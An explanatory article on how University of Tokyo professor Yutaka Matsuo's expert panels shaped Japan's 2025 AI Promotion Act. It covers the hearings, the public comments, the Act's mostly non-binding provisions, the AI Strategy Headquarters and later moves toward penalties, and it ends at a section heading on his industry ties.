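# Yutaka Matsuo and the making of Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act

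## From expert panels to a bill: Matsuo and the deliberations of 2024–2025

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is Japan's first law on artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and the government promulgated it on 4 June. The Act promotes AI research and use, creates an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and sets no penalties. It grew out of a report that two government panels adopted in February 2025. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both.

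Matsuo's field is deep learning, the training of the many-layered neural networks that underlie current AI systems. According to the University of Tokyo's profile *Yutaka Matsuo*, he earned a doctorate in engineering in 2002, worked at a national research institute, spent time at Stanford as a visiting researcher and became a full professor in 2019. In industry, he has chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017 and has been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investment company, since 2019. He became chair of the AI Strategy Council, his main government post, in 2023. Since the Act, he has also joined the board of Panasonic Holdings, in 2025, and a United Nations scientific panel on AI, in 2026.

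### Two panels, one chair

The chief cabinet secretary chairs the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, to which every minister belongs. In May 2023 the government set up the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) under it as a panel of outside experts. In July 2024 the AI Strategy Council created the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) to work out whether Japan needed an AI law.

The two panels' Interim Report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), lists their members. The Council had eight: Matsuo, two other University of Tokyo academics, a researcher on online information, a lawyer, and the heads of Sony's research company, the cloud firm Sakura Internet and Cork, an agency for authors. The Study Group had fourteen. Five came from companies or industry bodies, among them Fujitsu, NTT and Keidanren, the main business federation. Five were academics, including Matsuo, and two were practising lawyers. Akiko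 Murakami, head of the government's AI Safety Institute, was deputy chair, and Yuka Kakinuma of a consumer advisers' association held the remaining seat. One of the industry members, Ryutaro Okada, was executive director of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which Matsuo chairs. Nobody on the Study Group represented newspapers, musicians or illustrators, whose work AI developers use as training data, and members of the public later objected to their absence.

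The Study Group met in private. The AI Strategy Council's draft founding decision (2024) made closed meetings the rule and required the chair to publish the content of discussions, through minutes or some other means, but let him withhold all or part of it if he thought publication inappropriate. The published minutes identify ministers, witnesses and Matsuo when they speak, but not the other members, so outsiders can see which arguments the panel heard but can seldom tell who made them.

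### Guidelines first, and a push for something harder

Governments can respond to a new technology with hard law (binding statutes and regulations) or soft law (guidance, standards and codes that they ask people to follow). Japan began with soft law. During its 2023 presidency of the G7, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems and international guiding principles for everyone involved with AI. G7 leaders endorsed both that December. At home, two ministries issued non-binding AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The criminal code, privacy law and copyright law already applied to AI, but Japan had no statute specifically about AI.

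Pressure for legislation came from inside the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. In February 2024 a working group of the party's AI project team circulated a draft "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". It would have let the state designate developers of the largest general-purpose models, require them to test for dangers and report on their compliance, and penalise those that failed to. The team's AI White Paper that spring still included minimal legislation on the riskiest models, as part of a programme to make Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. Masaaki Taira, who led the team, later became digital minister and was still using that slogan when he addressed Matsuo's panels at their joint meeting on 26 December 2024.

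Civil servants were moving in a similar direction. On 22 May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team submitted a paper, *On the Approach to AI Institutions* (2024), to Matsuo's Council. The team had begun its research the previous November, after critics argued that self-regulation might not reduce the risks enough and that healthy competition might need rules. The paper kept soft law as the base and sorted companies by whether they develop AI or only provide and use it, and by whether the risk is high or low.

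The officials had little difficulty with three of the four resulting groups. They thought that low-risk developers, many of them start-ups and researchers, should face no regulation, and that guidelines would be enough for low-risk providers and users. Sector laws, the existing statutes for particular fields, already covered high-risk uses such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The fourth group was the developers of high-risk AI, especially large general-purpose models. The officials noted that the European Union and the United States had both placed duties on such companies, and proposed considering whether Japan needed a law to back up its guidelines.

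The officials had in mind co-regulation, in which a statute would set the basic duties on managing risk and sharing information, and a specialist body such as the AI Safety Institute would write the details with industry. They also reported calls for improvement orders and for publicly naming offenders in the case of AI that people were likely to misuse. They wrote only of what Japan might consider, and left open which companies a law would cover.

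The Council's members (2024) backed the paper. One of them expected criticism of the idea of legal rules for high-risk AI, and attributed much of it to the fact that nobody had yet defined "high risk" or specified which rules would suit it.

### Kishida's principles and the hearings

The Study Group first met on 2 August 2024, jointly with the Council and in front of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The minutes of that meeting (2024) record Kishida calling it, in effect, the kick-off of the debate on institutions, including whether to have a law at all. He gave the panel four principles:

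- Japan should respond to risk and promote innovation together, with guidelines as the base and measures in proportion to the risk.
- The system should be flexible enough to keep up with technology and business.
- It should follow international guidelines and work alongside other countries' rules.
- The government should buy and use AI properly itself, because its practice influences everyone else's.

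Matsuo welcomed the early start and promised an interim report for the autumn. Some members wanted as little regulation as possible, while others favoured requiring developers of general-purpose AI to report on its risks.

Fifteen outside witnesses then gave evidence over three sessions. The witnesses at the first, on 23 August, were the legal scholar George Shishido, the education company Benesse, the city of Kobe (which had passed its own AI ordinance that March), a practising lawyer and a network of AI research institutions. Most of the witnesses at the two September sessions came from business.

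On 10 September 2024, the AI company ABEJA told the panel that nobody can judge an AI system's risk apart from its use, so Japan should rely on sector-specific laws and soft law. It argued that regulating large generative models as such would hold back innovation, and that making firms disclose their safety tests would achieve little while everyone tested differently. Preferred Networks, a developer of Japanese models, wanted legislation only where market pressure failed. It opposed rules triggered by a model's size because data quality was coming to matter more, and it doubted that foreign companies would give Japan security information even if Japanese law required it. The delivery company Yamato Transport worried that too much regulation would itself be a risk. An expert from Japan's committee on international AI standards said that European law and technical standards are designed to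 fit together, and that Japan had no comparable arrangement.

Two days later (2024), the large platforms gave their views. Google wanted each regulator to apply existing law in its own sector, with new legislation only to fill the gaps. Meta, which releases its models for others to modify, argued that the original developer should not be held responsible for misuse by others downstream. NTT and the banking group Sumitomo Mitsui wanted the government to collect cases of actual harm and base any legislation on them. Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University, asked for clear rules on who is liable when AI causes damage.

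Microsoft's Japanese arm went further than the other companies. It proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government, and having the state license the computing infrastructure on which such models run. Industry therefore did not uniformly oppose binding rules, although most of the business witnesses asked for sector laws and guidelines. At the end of the 10 September session, one participant said that industry's views were now fairly clear and hoped that later meetings would turn to the general public's. The published schedule lists no hearing devoted to the public's views.

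### The draft report and the order for a bill

The Study Group next met on 26 December 2024, fifteen weeks after its 12 September meeting. It met twice that day, with a finished draft to consider. The second meeting, again joint with the Council, lasted half an hour at the prime minister's office. Members commented, Matsuo asked them to leave any small edits to him, and nobody objected. He then summarised the draft and called on the government to prepare a bill quickly. Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister in October, told his ministers to submit one to the Diet soon and announced an AI Strategy Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet.

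The panels started from the principle that the state should regulate by law only where it cannot expect companies to act on their own. They reasoned that penalties make rules enforceable but can stunt the field, and that lawmakers need time to define an offence precisely. They also thought Japanese companies were so careful about compliance that a new regulation might deter them more than it should. Japan was already behind in using the technology. The panels cited a survey in which 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. But in another survey in the same report, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought current rules made it safe to use.

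The panels did want a statute to create a central command for AI policy, with a national strategy and the authority to ask ministries for cooperation. They also wanted it to provide for government guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, and to give the government legal grounds to survey how companies develop and use AI, look into serious incidents, and offer guidance and advice. Businesses in Japan and abroad would be expected to supply information. The panels proposed no penalties, and in their view a statutory responsibility would exert some discipline on companies even without them.

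Everything else would stay with sector laws, procurement guidelines and voluntary certification. To show how much existing law covered, the panels printed a table matching each AI risk with the statutes that apply to it. In the final version, the only risk with no law listed is humans losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks.

Set beside the officials' paper of May 2024, the Interim Report is a good deal milder towards developers.

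| Subject | Officials' paper, May 2024 | Interim Report, February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of large, high-risk models | Consider a law with duties on risk management and disclosure | No separate duties; general guidelines and requests for information | Dropped |
| Harmful or easily misused AI | Investigate and warn the public; some call for improvement orders and public naming | Investigate, advise those involved and inform the public | Investigation kept, orders and naming dropped |
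| Foreign companies | Cover them, and consider measures against AI from those that do not comply | Cover them, working through their Japanese offices where possible | Kept in scope, softened in enforcement |
| Labels on AI-made content | Consider a duty to label deepfakes | Watch other countries' duties; support watermarks and similar tools | Softened |
| Medical devices, vehicles, infrastructure | Sector laws | Sector laws | Kept |
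| Government's own use of AI | Set standards for buying and using it | Write procurement guidelines | Kept |

The biggest proposal the panels dropped was the plan for high-risk developers, partly because of the difficulty of setting a computing threshold. The European Union had applied its most demanding duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a 2023 American executive order had set a threshold of 10²⁶. The panels noted that developers were now building capable models that did not depend on scale, so such a threshold might cover the wrong ones. Preferred Networks had said much the same in September. Microsoft had defended thresholds as practical because a data-centre operator can see when a customer crosses one.

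The duties were already missing from the draft of 26 December 2024, so President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 cannot have caused the change. However, Trump had won the election before the draft was issued, and officials could guess that he would revoke the order.

### What the public asked for

The government opened the draft to comment from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 4,557 comments, according to the secretariat's *Results of the Call for Opinions on the Draft Interim Report* (2025). Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations.

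The individual commenters wanted much of what had just been dropped. They wrote that existing law and guidelines were not enough and asked for regulation with penalties. Many complained that AI developers trained on creative work without permission and should have to disclose their training data. Others wanted compulsory watermarks to combat sexual deepfakes and defamation, or wanted rights holders included as panel members and witnesses. Nearly a quarter of all individual comments (975) concerned the draft's passage on choosing between hard and soft law.

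Organisations mostly worried about the opposite danger. They asked the government to keep investigations and certification from becoming burdensome, protect trade secrets, define its terms and keep its approach consistent with other countries'. Amazon urged caution about any demand for training data. SoftBank Corp., the telecoms arm of the group on whose board Matsuo sits, wanted the same rules for foreign and domestic firms. But the organisations also disagreed among themselves. The newspaper publishers' association called for a duty to disclose training data, and the recording industry's association called for compulsory labels on AI-made content.

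These figures show that the panels received many calls for binding rules before they adopted the report. They do not measure public opinion, since respondents to a government consultation are self-selected.

The secretariat made modest edits. It added recent crimes involving AI and two more areas of law to the table of risks, updated the passage on American policy, mentioned that some countries require labels on AI content, and inserted a line on retraining and AI literacy. It came closest to meeting the individuals' demands by listing what the future nonbinding guidelines might cover, including steps to reduce harmful outputs and "appropriate transparency" about training data. It answered most other comments with a stock phrase, that it would take note of the opinion for future policy.

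At the joint meeting of 4 February 2025, the secretariat said that none of the changes to the text altered its substance, according to the minutes (2025). Members approved the text without objection, and it became the Interim Report. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, said the government aimed to submit a bill in the Diet session then under way.

The cabinet approved the bill within weeks, on 28 February. The House of Representatives passed it on 24 April, and the House of Councillors gave final approval on 28 May, less than four months after the panels signed off their report.

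## What the AI Promotion Act does and how the AI Strategy Headquarters works

The AI Promotion Act is a short law that mostly assigns tasks to the government. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles. According to One Asia Lawyers (2026), a law-firm group, only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. The Act is a basic law, a type of statute that Japan uses to set principles and establish institutions, leaving the detailed rules to plans, guidelines and other laws.

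### Purpose, definition and principles

The purpose of the Act, under Article 1, is to improve people's lives and develop the economy by systematically promoting AI research and use. Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" as both technology that artificially substitutes for the human abilities of cognition, inference and judgement, and the information-processing technology that lets a system take an input, apply those abilities and return a result.

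In January 2025 the Cabinet Office gave the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, a written clause-by-clause explanation of the draft. Officials listed machine learning and language processing as examples of the first part of the definition, and chips that speed up training and watermarks that identify AI-made content as examples of the second. They mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but the wording does not exclude a tool built for one task. The definition has no risk classes or computing-power threshold, so the same few duties apply to a simple screening program and to the largest language model.

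Most of the principles in Article 3 are about promoting AI. Under them, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI at home, make its AI industry more competitive, treat the stages from basic research to daily use as connected, and take a leading role in international cooperation. Article 3(4) is the protective principle. It states that misuse can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for countermeasures, including transparency about how people develop and use AI.

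The officials' paper gives examples of misuse, such as a developer that knowingly trains on a pirate site and does nothing to stop its model producing near copies, or an employee who types customers' details into an AI service without checking who will see them. The Act forbids neither, so any penalty would have to come from copyright or privacy law.

### Who must do what

| Who | Article | Duty |
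|---|---|---|
| National government | 4 | Draw up and carry out AI policy; use AI in its own offices |
| Local governments | 5 | Make AI policies suited to their areas |
| Universities and other research bodies | 6 | Endeavour to do research, spread the results, train people and cooperate with government measures |
| Businesses | 7 | Endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries with AI; cooperate with government measures |
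| Citizens | 8 | Endeavour to learn about AI and cooperate with government measures |

Businesses "must cooperate" under the Act, while research bodies and citizens need only try to. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, wrongly describes the business duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate". In Article 7, "endeavor" applies only to using AI productively. Cabinet Office officials chose the stronger wording for businesses because they saw companies as the link between research and society.

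The duty is still hard to enforce. It applies to whatever measures the national and local governments take under Articles 4 and 5, and the Act does not specify what a company has to hand over or by when. The Act gives officials no right to enter premises or seize records. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Act only allows them to ask again or offer advice.

"Business" here covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their own business. Article 7 makes no exception for foreign companies, so on a natural reading it applies to an American or Chinese firm that offers an AI service in Japan, as the Interim Report had intended. But the Act does not require such a firm to appoint a representative in Japan, and it gives officials no way to compel a firm abroad.

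### Guidelines, investigations and the question of naming

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with the intent of international norms. The officials' paper cites the Hiroshima AI Process documents as existing examples of such norms and describes the guidelines as non-binding.

Article 16 gives the government the power to investigate. The government collects information on AI research and use in Japan and abroad. It also analyses cases where someone has infringed people's rights by using or developing AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way, and considers how to respond. Based on its findings, it gives guidance, advice and information to businesses, research bodies and others, or takes "other necessary measures". The officials expected this to mean surveys, inquiries into particular cases, public warnings and reviews of existing rules.

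The Act does not let the government fine a company, license a model, ban a product or order a recall. The phrase "other necessary measures" does not grant these powers either, because Japanese authorities need an explicit basis in statute to impose duties or penalties.

It is less clear whether the government may publicly name an offending company. The Act does not mention naming. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, a one-page official summary, lists "guidance, advice and announcement" among the government's tools. "Announcement" sounds like publicity, but the Japanese half of the document uses 情報提供, which means providing information. FPF describes a "name and shame" mechanism but attributes it to Japanese news reports. According to the minutes (2025), Ishiba told the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025 that the power involved investigating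 violations and then guiding or advising businesses where necessary. He did not mention naming.

Other Japanese laws explicitly allow the government to name companies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for instance, lets the labour minister publish the name of an employer that ignores a recommendation. Naming a company under the AI Promotion Act would therefore rest on a broad reading of "provide information", which the company could dispute.

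### The AI Strategy Headquarters

Article 19 places the AI Strategy Headquarters under the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputy chairs, and every other minister is a member (Articles 22 to 24). The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes its implementation and coordinates AI policy across government.

Most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025, but the chapters on the plan and the Headquarters followed on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act. The Headquarters first met on 12 September. According to the minutes, the meeting lasted 20 minutes, and ministers described their departments' AI work and approved the items before them.

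Article 25 lets the Headquarters request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public bodies. If it finds a particular need, it can also ask anyone else for help. The officials who drafted this second power had in mind hearings with outside experts, and the Act sets no penalty for refusing. The Headquarters has more influence over the ministries, because their ministers sit on it and the prime minister chairs it. Many of those ministries can issue binding orders under sector laws, which the Headquarters cannot do.

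The Cabinet Office runs the secretariat (Article 26) through its science, technology and innovation bureau. At its first meeting, the Headquarters also set up a promotion council of senior officials from across government, chaired by the minister for AI strategy.

The Expert Panel on AI Strategy (人工知能戦略専門調査会) provides outside advice. The draft decision creating the panel gave it three main subjects: the guidelines under Article 13, the investigations under Article 16 and the plan under Article 18. The prime minister appoints the members, who elect their own chair.

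They chose Matsuo. There are sixteen members, including all eight from the old AI Strategy Council. The others include the head of the AI Safety Institute, a co-founder of the Japanese AI developer Sakana AI, and the head of ABEJA, which argued in 2024 against regulating large models as such. No member comes from a consumer group. Only ministers sit on the Headquarters itself, but Matsuo chairs the body that advises it on nearly everything the Act requires it to produce.

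### Guidelines and two plans in seven months

On 19 December 2025 the Headquarters adopted the Appropriateness Guidelines, which are addressed to everyone involved with AI. The Act sets no penalty for ignoring them, but the law firm One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to assume they have nothing to do. In the firm's view, these guidelines and the older AI Guidelines for Business, which the government last updated in March 2026, contain the practical rules that the Act leaves out.

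The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan four days later, on 23 December. It followed four policies that Ishiba had set out in September: use AI, create AI, make AI more trustworthy and work alongside AI. As an example of the first policy, the government began giving its staff access to GENAI, a generative AI service now available to 180,000 employees.

On 19 December, before the cabinet had adopted the first plan, Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, told the Headquarters to expand the plan by the following summer. According to a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026, she wanted a roadmap for public and private investment, with targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy.

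Later events added other reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) gives most weight to the rise of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks, check the results and try again. It also acknowledges that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. A third concern was cyberattacks by AI that finds and exploits software weaknesses on its own. *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a Japan Herald article based on a Jiji Press report, links that concern to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

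The revised plan keeps the four policies but changes their emphasis. To promote AI, it concentrates on "vertical AI", meaning systems built for one industry or field, and "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles. Another aim is to keep Japan from depending too heavily on any one country or company for AI. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, told the Expert Panel that the government envisaged more than 100 trillion yen of public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040.

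On the protective side, the plan promises:

- faster use of the investigation power in Article 16;
- more staff and technical capacity for the AI Safety Institute, so that it can evaluate the most capable models;
- a system for gathering reports of AI incidents at the Headquarters;
- wider public advice services for people whom AI has harmed;
- continuous review of AI rules, including the Act itself.

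The last promise goes further than the Act, whose supplementary provisions require the government to review the law and make any changes it finds necessary but set no date.

The public had five days to comment on the draft plan, from 19 to 23 June 2026, and sent about 9,000 comments. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the Expert Panel, suspected that bots had written many of them. At the panel's meeting on 26 June, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo objected that the draft contained little about accountability, while the legal scholar Naoto Ikegai welcomed the commitment to keep reviewing the Act. The members left the final text to Matsuo, who also announced a new working group on AI rules. The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July.

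By November the working group was discussing binding rules. According to the news site 日本時事新聞, the outline the group considered on 18 November would require providers, including foreign ones, to take safety measures and report to the government if they offered highly capable AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a government AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November to amend the Act and introduce penalties. Until the Diet passes such a bill, the government has only the powers in the 2025 Act.

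### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose that an employer in Osaka screens job applications with an AI tool, and a journalist shows that the tool scores women below equally qualified men. Article 7 applies both to the vendor, which sells an AI service, and to the employer, which uses one. The Act would allow the government to take four steps:

1. It could open an inquiry under Article 16 and ask both companies for test results and records of rejected applicants. They would have a duty to cooperate but would face no penalty under the Act for refusing.
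2. The Headquarters could ask the labour ministry for any relevant information under Article 25.
3. The government could advise the vendor to correct the tool and the employer to stop relying on it, and warn other employers about the problem.
4. It could use what it learned to revise its guidelines or propose a new law.

If the vendor kept selling the tool unchanged, any compulsion would have to come from sector laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act bans sex discrimination in recruitment and lets the labour ministry demand a report from the employer, who faces a small fine for failing to provide one. The ministry can then recommend a change and publish the employer's name if it does not comply. Other statutes cover disability and age.

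Privacy law could also apply if either company had misused applicants' data. The Personal Information Protection Commission can order a company to stop, and disobeying the order is a crime. A vendor that scored candidates and also matched them with employers for a fee might need a job-placement licence, which the labour ministry could withdraw. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office's regulatory reform staff told the Expert Panel that they were still studying how those licensing rules relate to AI interviews and AI scouting.

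Now suppose the tool treats men and women alike but marks down anyone who has been out of work for a year. No Japanese statute specifically forbids this, though many people would call it unfair, and the Supreme Court held in 1973 that employers are broadly free to choose whom they hire. If the companies had handled the data lawfully, the government could advise them to change the tool, but no authority could make them do so. A rejected applicant could sue for damages but would have no clear legal ban to rely on. The amendments outlined in November 2026 would probably make no difference, because they target models that could help someone mount an attack.

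The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, whichever trait it penalises. The vendor would have to control the risk of bias and allow for human oversight, and regulators could order the tool off the market or impose fines. These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, according to *ARC Watching* (January 2026), a Japanese research newsletter. The EU was still considering the change in March 2026, according to an overview by Japan's AI Quality Management Initiative.

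## Matsuo's case for promotion with few new rules, and how far the Act reflects it

Matsuo has argued under his own name for this kind of arrangement, in which the government can advise AI companies but rarely compel them. He did so at a roundtable in April 2024, at joint meetings of his two panels that August and December, before the House of Representatives in spring 2025, and at a Council meeting in June 2025. The panels' minutes don't name the speaker for most other remarks, so those can't be attributed to him.

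### Behind, with more to gain

His argument starts from Japan's weakness. In *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?*, a roundtable that the Japan Economic Foundation held on 4 April 2024, he called Japan "completely behind the rest of the world in the digital field". Most of the digital products that people in Japan use come from abroad, and he mentioned Zoom, Word, PowerPoint and the Mac. Because AI is also a digital technology, Japanese companies would be competing with rivals that were already strong.

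Matsuo argued that winners use their current advantage to build the next one, while losers have to keep making the best moves they can and wait for an opportunity. He thought a change of administration in the United States might bring one.

The government later made the same diagnosis when it argued for the bill. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill ranked Japan twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $700 million compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. It also cited a survey in which 47% of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, while 85% of American and 73% of German companies did.

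In June 2025, five days after the Diet passed the Act, Matsuo told the Council that Japan had a lot of room to grow because it had made so little progress with digital technology and AI. According to the minutes, he said he had told the House of Representatives the same thing as a witness. He expected AI to improve medical care, reduce the workload of medical staff, speed up government paperwork and make robots more capable. He also wanted to see more start-ups and more people trained at universities and technical colleges, so that Japan could develop more AI itself and eliminate its "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays other countries for digital services and what it earns from them.

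The House's Cabinet Committee attached a resolution to the bill on 24 April 2025. It asked the government to consider the benefits of adopting AI and how to minimise the risks, and to support Japanese-language models, since most generative AI services used in Japan were foreign. These requests are close to Matsuo's views, but the government had been making similar arguments for months, so the resolution is weak evidence that his testimony changed anyone's mind.

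The argument has a gap. Being behind is an advantage only if whatever held Japan back goes away, and strict AI law cannot have been what held it back, because Japan fell behind while it had no AI statute.

### The trouble with unclear law

Matsuo's explanation was that people in Japanese companies stop when the law is unclear. At the roundtable he described a debate about whether Singapore's copyright law might apply if a company trains a model on a cloud server in Singapore. He saw almost no real risk of that, but once somebody has raised the possibility, the employee in charge finds it harder to go ahead. Companies also wondered whether a language model trained on personal information is itself personal information. Legal experts could only say that it might be, and in the end, he said, "nothing can be done".

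He wanted the government to help set precedents, with legal experts commenting on them, so that no individual employee had to take responsibility for the decision. He was asking for clearer law rather than less law. A precise new duty might therefore have helped, though a vague one would have made the problem worse. The Act settles neither of his examples, which still depend on copyright and privacy law.

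### The rules he would accept

At the roundtable, Matsuo said that developers needed to be clearer about what data their models are trained on, and needed guardrails against output that could lead to danger or discrimination. At the time, he described these mainly as technical problems that required research. He placed Japan and Britain between the EU, which had taken a strong regulatory position, and the United States, which was focused on innovation, and he thought this was a good position for Japan.

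On 2 August 2024, according to the minutes, Matsuo told Prime Minister Kishida that Japan had to keep pushing AI use and development, and that for this very reason it should make AI safer through both technology and institutions. On this view, safety measures help adoption because people are readier to use what they trust. Kishida said much the same a few minutes later, so the idea was not Matsuo's alone. Matsuo also read out opinions from Council members, presenting them as theirs. One member wanted legal measures, which could start small as long as they did not come too late.

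His fullest statement came on 26 December 2024, when he presented the draft report to Prime Minister Ishiba. He said Japan should use its existing laws and guidelines and avoid excessive rules that would hold back innovation, while still taking necessary measures. The minutes show him endorsing each of the draft's main proposals. Sector laws would be enough for important systems, and ministries could revise them as AI spread. For other risks, including those of large general-purpose models, he relied on guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, investigations of malicious cases and monitoring of the main AI companies. He wanted a stronger central body because AI policy involved so many subjects and people. He also thought technical tools, such as provenance records for online content, could help.

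To promote AI, Matsuo asked for continued public and private effort on foundation models, computing power, specialist training and data, with priority for fields such as robotics, medicine and disaster prevention. He introduced all of this as an outline of the draft, so he was willing to recommend it to a prime minister, but the ideas may not have been his originally.

After Ishiba spoke, Matsuo added a more personal comment. He said he had been struck during the Study Group's discussion earlier that day that the scheme did not fit a simple choice between hard and soft law and was perhaps the most advanced in the world. It relied on soft law where appropriate, he said, but the technology was moving fast, and a stronger central body, "a certain degree" of investigative power and requests for information from companies would let the government respond quickly.

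This is a fair description of the Act, but whether it was the most advanced system in the world is a matter of opinion.

Matsuo did not set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts are consistent with each other. The argument is that nobody can say with confidence which risks of AI will become serious, and a detailed statute takes a long time to write and change. Ministries already regulate the fields where a faulty AI system is most likely to injure someone. Parliament should therefore first give the government a way to monitor what is happening and someone to coordinate the response, and new duties can wait until a particular need appears. Meanwhile, companies that are already nervous about the law go ahead with using AI.

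The argument depends on the government being able to find out what companies are doing. If a company can decline to answer the government's questions without legal penalty, the companies that most concern officials may also be the ones that disclose the least to them.

### Matsuo's position and the Act, point by point

Matsuo is on record supporting four of the five main features of the Act's approach to risk. The table compares them and shows where else each idea appeared at the same time or earlier.

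| Feature of the Act | Is Matsuo on record for it? | Who else supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Central body under the prime minister | Yes. He asked for a stronger central body in December 2024, though he did not specify its membership | Cabinet Office officials, in a bill paper of November 2024 |
| Guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process | Yes, in December 2024 | Kishida, who made conformity with international guidelines one of his principles in August 2024 |
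| Power to investigate | Yes, for malicious cases | Officials, in their paper of May 2024 |
| Reliance on sector laws | Yes, with revisions where needed | The same officials, and most business witnesses |
| No penalties | Not directly. He opposed excessive rules and presented a draft without penalties | Both panels, in the Interim Report |

Matsuo came closest to giving a view on penalties in June 2025, when he summed up what Council members had just said. One member, unnamed in the minutes, had acknowledged that the Act was weak on enforcement but said this might be a strength. The member argued that authorities often hesitate to use a law with penalties when a case is not clear-cut, and that without penalties, officials might look into grey areas sooner and companies might be less defensive. Matsuo relayed this as a member's opinion and did not add his own.

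The Act also reflects his wish to promote AI, at least in outline. The government's one-page summary lists research, shared facilities, specialist training and education among the Act's basic measures. How much each receives depends on budgets and the AI Basic Plan.

### How much was Matsuo's doing?

Similarities between Matsuo's views and the Act do not prove that he was responsible for them. He did have opportunities to influence the Act. He chaired both panels, spoke for them to two prime ministers and had the members' permission to settle the last edits to the draft. That permission covered only small corrections before the public consultation.

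The better case for his influence rests on earlier events. The Council he chaired first met on 11 May 2023 and published a provisional list of AI policy issues 15 days later. According to an economy ministry official at the April 2024 roundtable, the Council first discussed the draft AI Guidelines for Business at the end of 2023. The Council had therefore considered the soft-law system that the Act builds on before anyone asked the Study Group about a statute.

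Officials wrote the text of the law. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office's science and technology bureau prepared a paper on the bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which already had sections on why AI needed its own law, on a national strategy and on a headquarters to promote it, with blanks where the names would go. The Study Group was then between its September hearings and its December meeting.

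By December the blanks were gone. An outline of the bill named an AI Strategy Headquarters and an AI Basic Plan, and set out principles and responsibilities close to those in the Act. An explanation of each article followed in January 2025. On 20 January, three days before the public consultation closed, the officials were answering the Legislation Bureau's comments on wording. According to their written reply, the draft could be read as saying that citizens should take an interest in the promotion of AI research, and the Bureau asked whether the officials really meant AI itself.

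The dates show that officials had designed the main institutions before the Study Group discussed a finished draft report, but they do not rule out a role for Matsuo in the design. He may have discussed it with officials during the autumn, and officials may have drawn on what they heard at his hearings. On 26 December he thanked the members for their opinions and the secretariat for compiling the report.

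The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had also started work on AI policy early. A timeline in Matsuo's slides for the Council meeting of 22 May 2024 shows the party's AI project team starting work in February 2023, three months before his Council. The team's draft white paper of 30 March 2023 opened with the need for a new national AI strategy. The team consulted experts of its own, so some of its ideas may have originated with researchers.

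The party's aim of an "AI-friendly" country then spread through the government. Ishiba told the panels in December 2024 that Japan should become the easiest place in the world to develop and deploy AI. Digital minister Taira repeated the party's version at the February 2025 meeting, and the official summary of the Act ends with the same aim. Matsuo did not use the slogan in his recorded remarks at the August, December and June meetings. The slogan does not explain why the law was so light, because in early 2024 the party's own team had wanted binding duties for the developers of the largest models.

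Business pressure fits that change better. Some panel members shared the business witnesses' preference for guidelines and sector laws. In August 2024 one member warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, there would be no advantage in developing AI in Japan. In December another praised the draft for giving business ample consideration and asked the government to listen to industry when it wrote the law. But one member wanted strict legal rules against AI-enabled fraud on consumers, and another had noticed that foreign companies lost interest in Japan's guidelines as soon as they heard there was no penalty for ignoring them.

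Donald Trump's election in November 2024 gave the panels another reason to avoid strict duties, which would now have set Japan further apart from the United States. The election's effect is hard to separate from that of the business lobby, because both pushed toward lighter regulation during the same few months.

Most plausibly, officials built the institutions, the party supplied the political goal, and business opinion and events abroad helped remove the duties on large developers. Matsuo agreed with the result, lent it his authority as a leading AI researcher, and steered it through two panels without a formal objection. A chair who opposed it could have caused real difficulty. But others described each of the five features in the table before he did or at the same time, and another chair with similar views would probably have delivered a similar law.

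He has had a longer role in carrying out the law. He chaired the Expert Panel on AI Strategy from its first meeting in September 2025, led its discussion of the plan and guidelines that November, and was still its chair in April 2026.

### The industry ties

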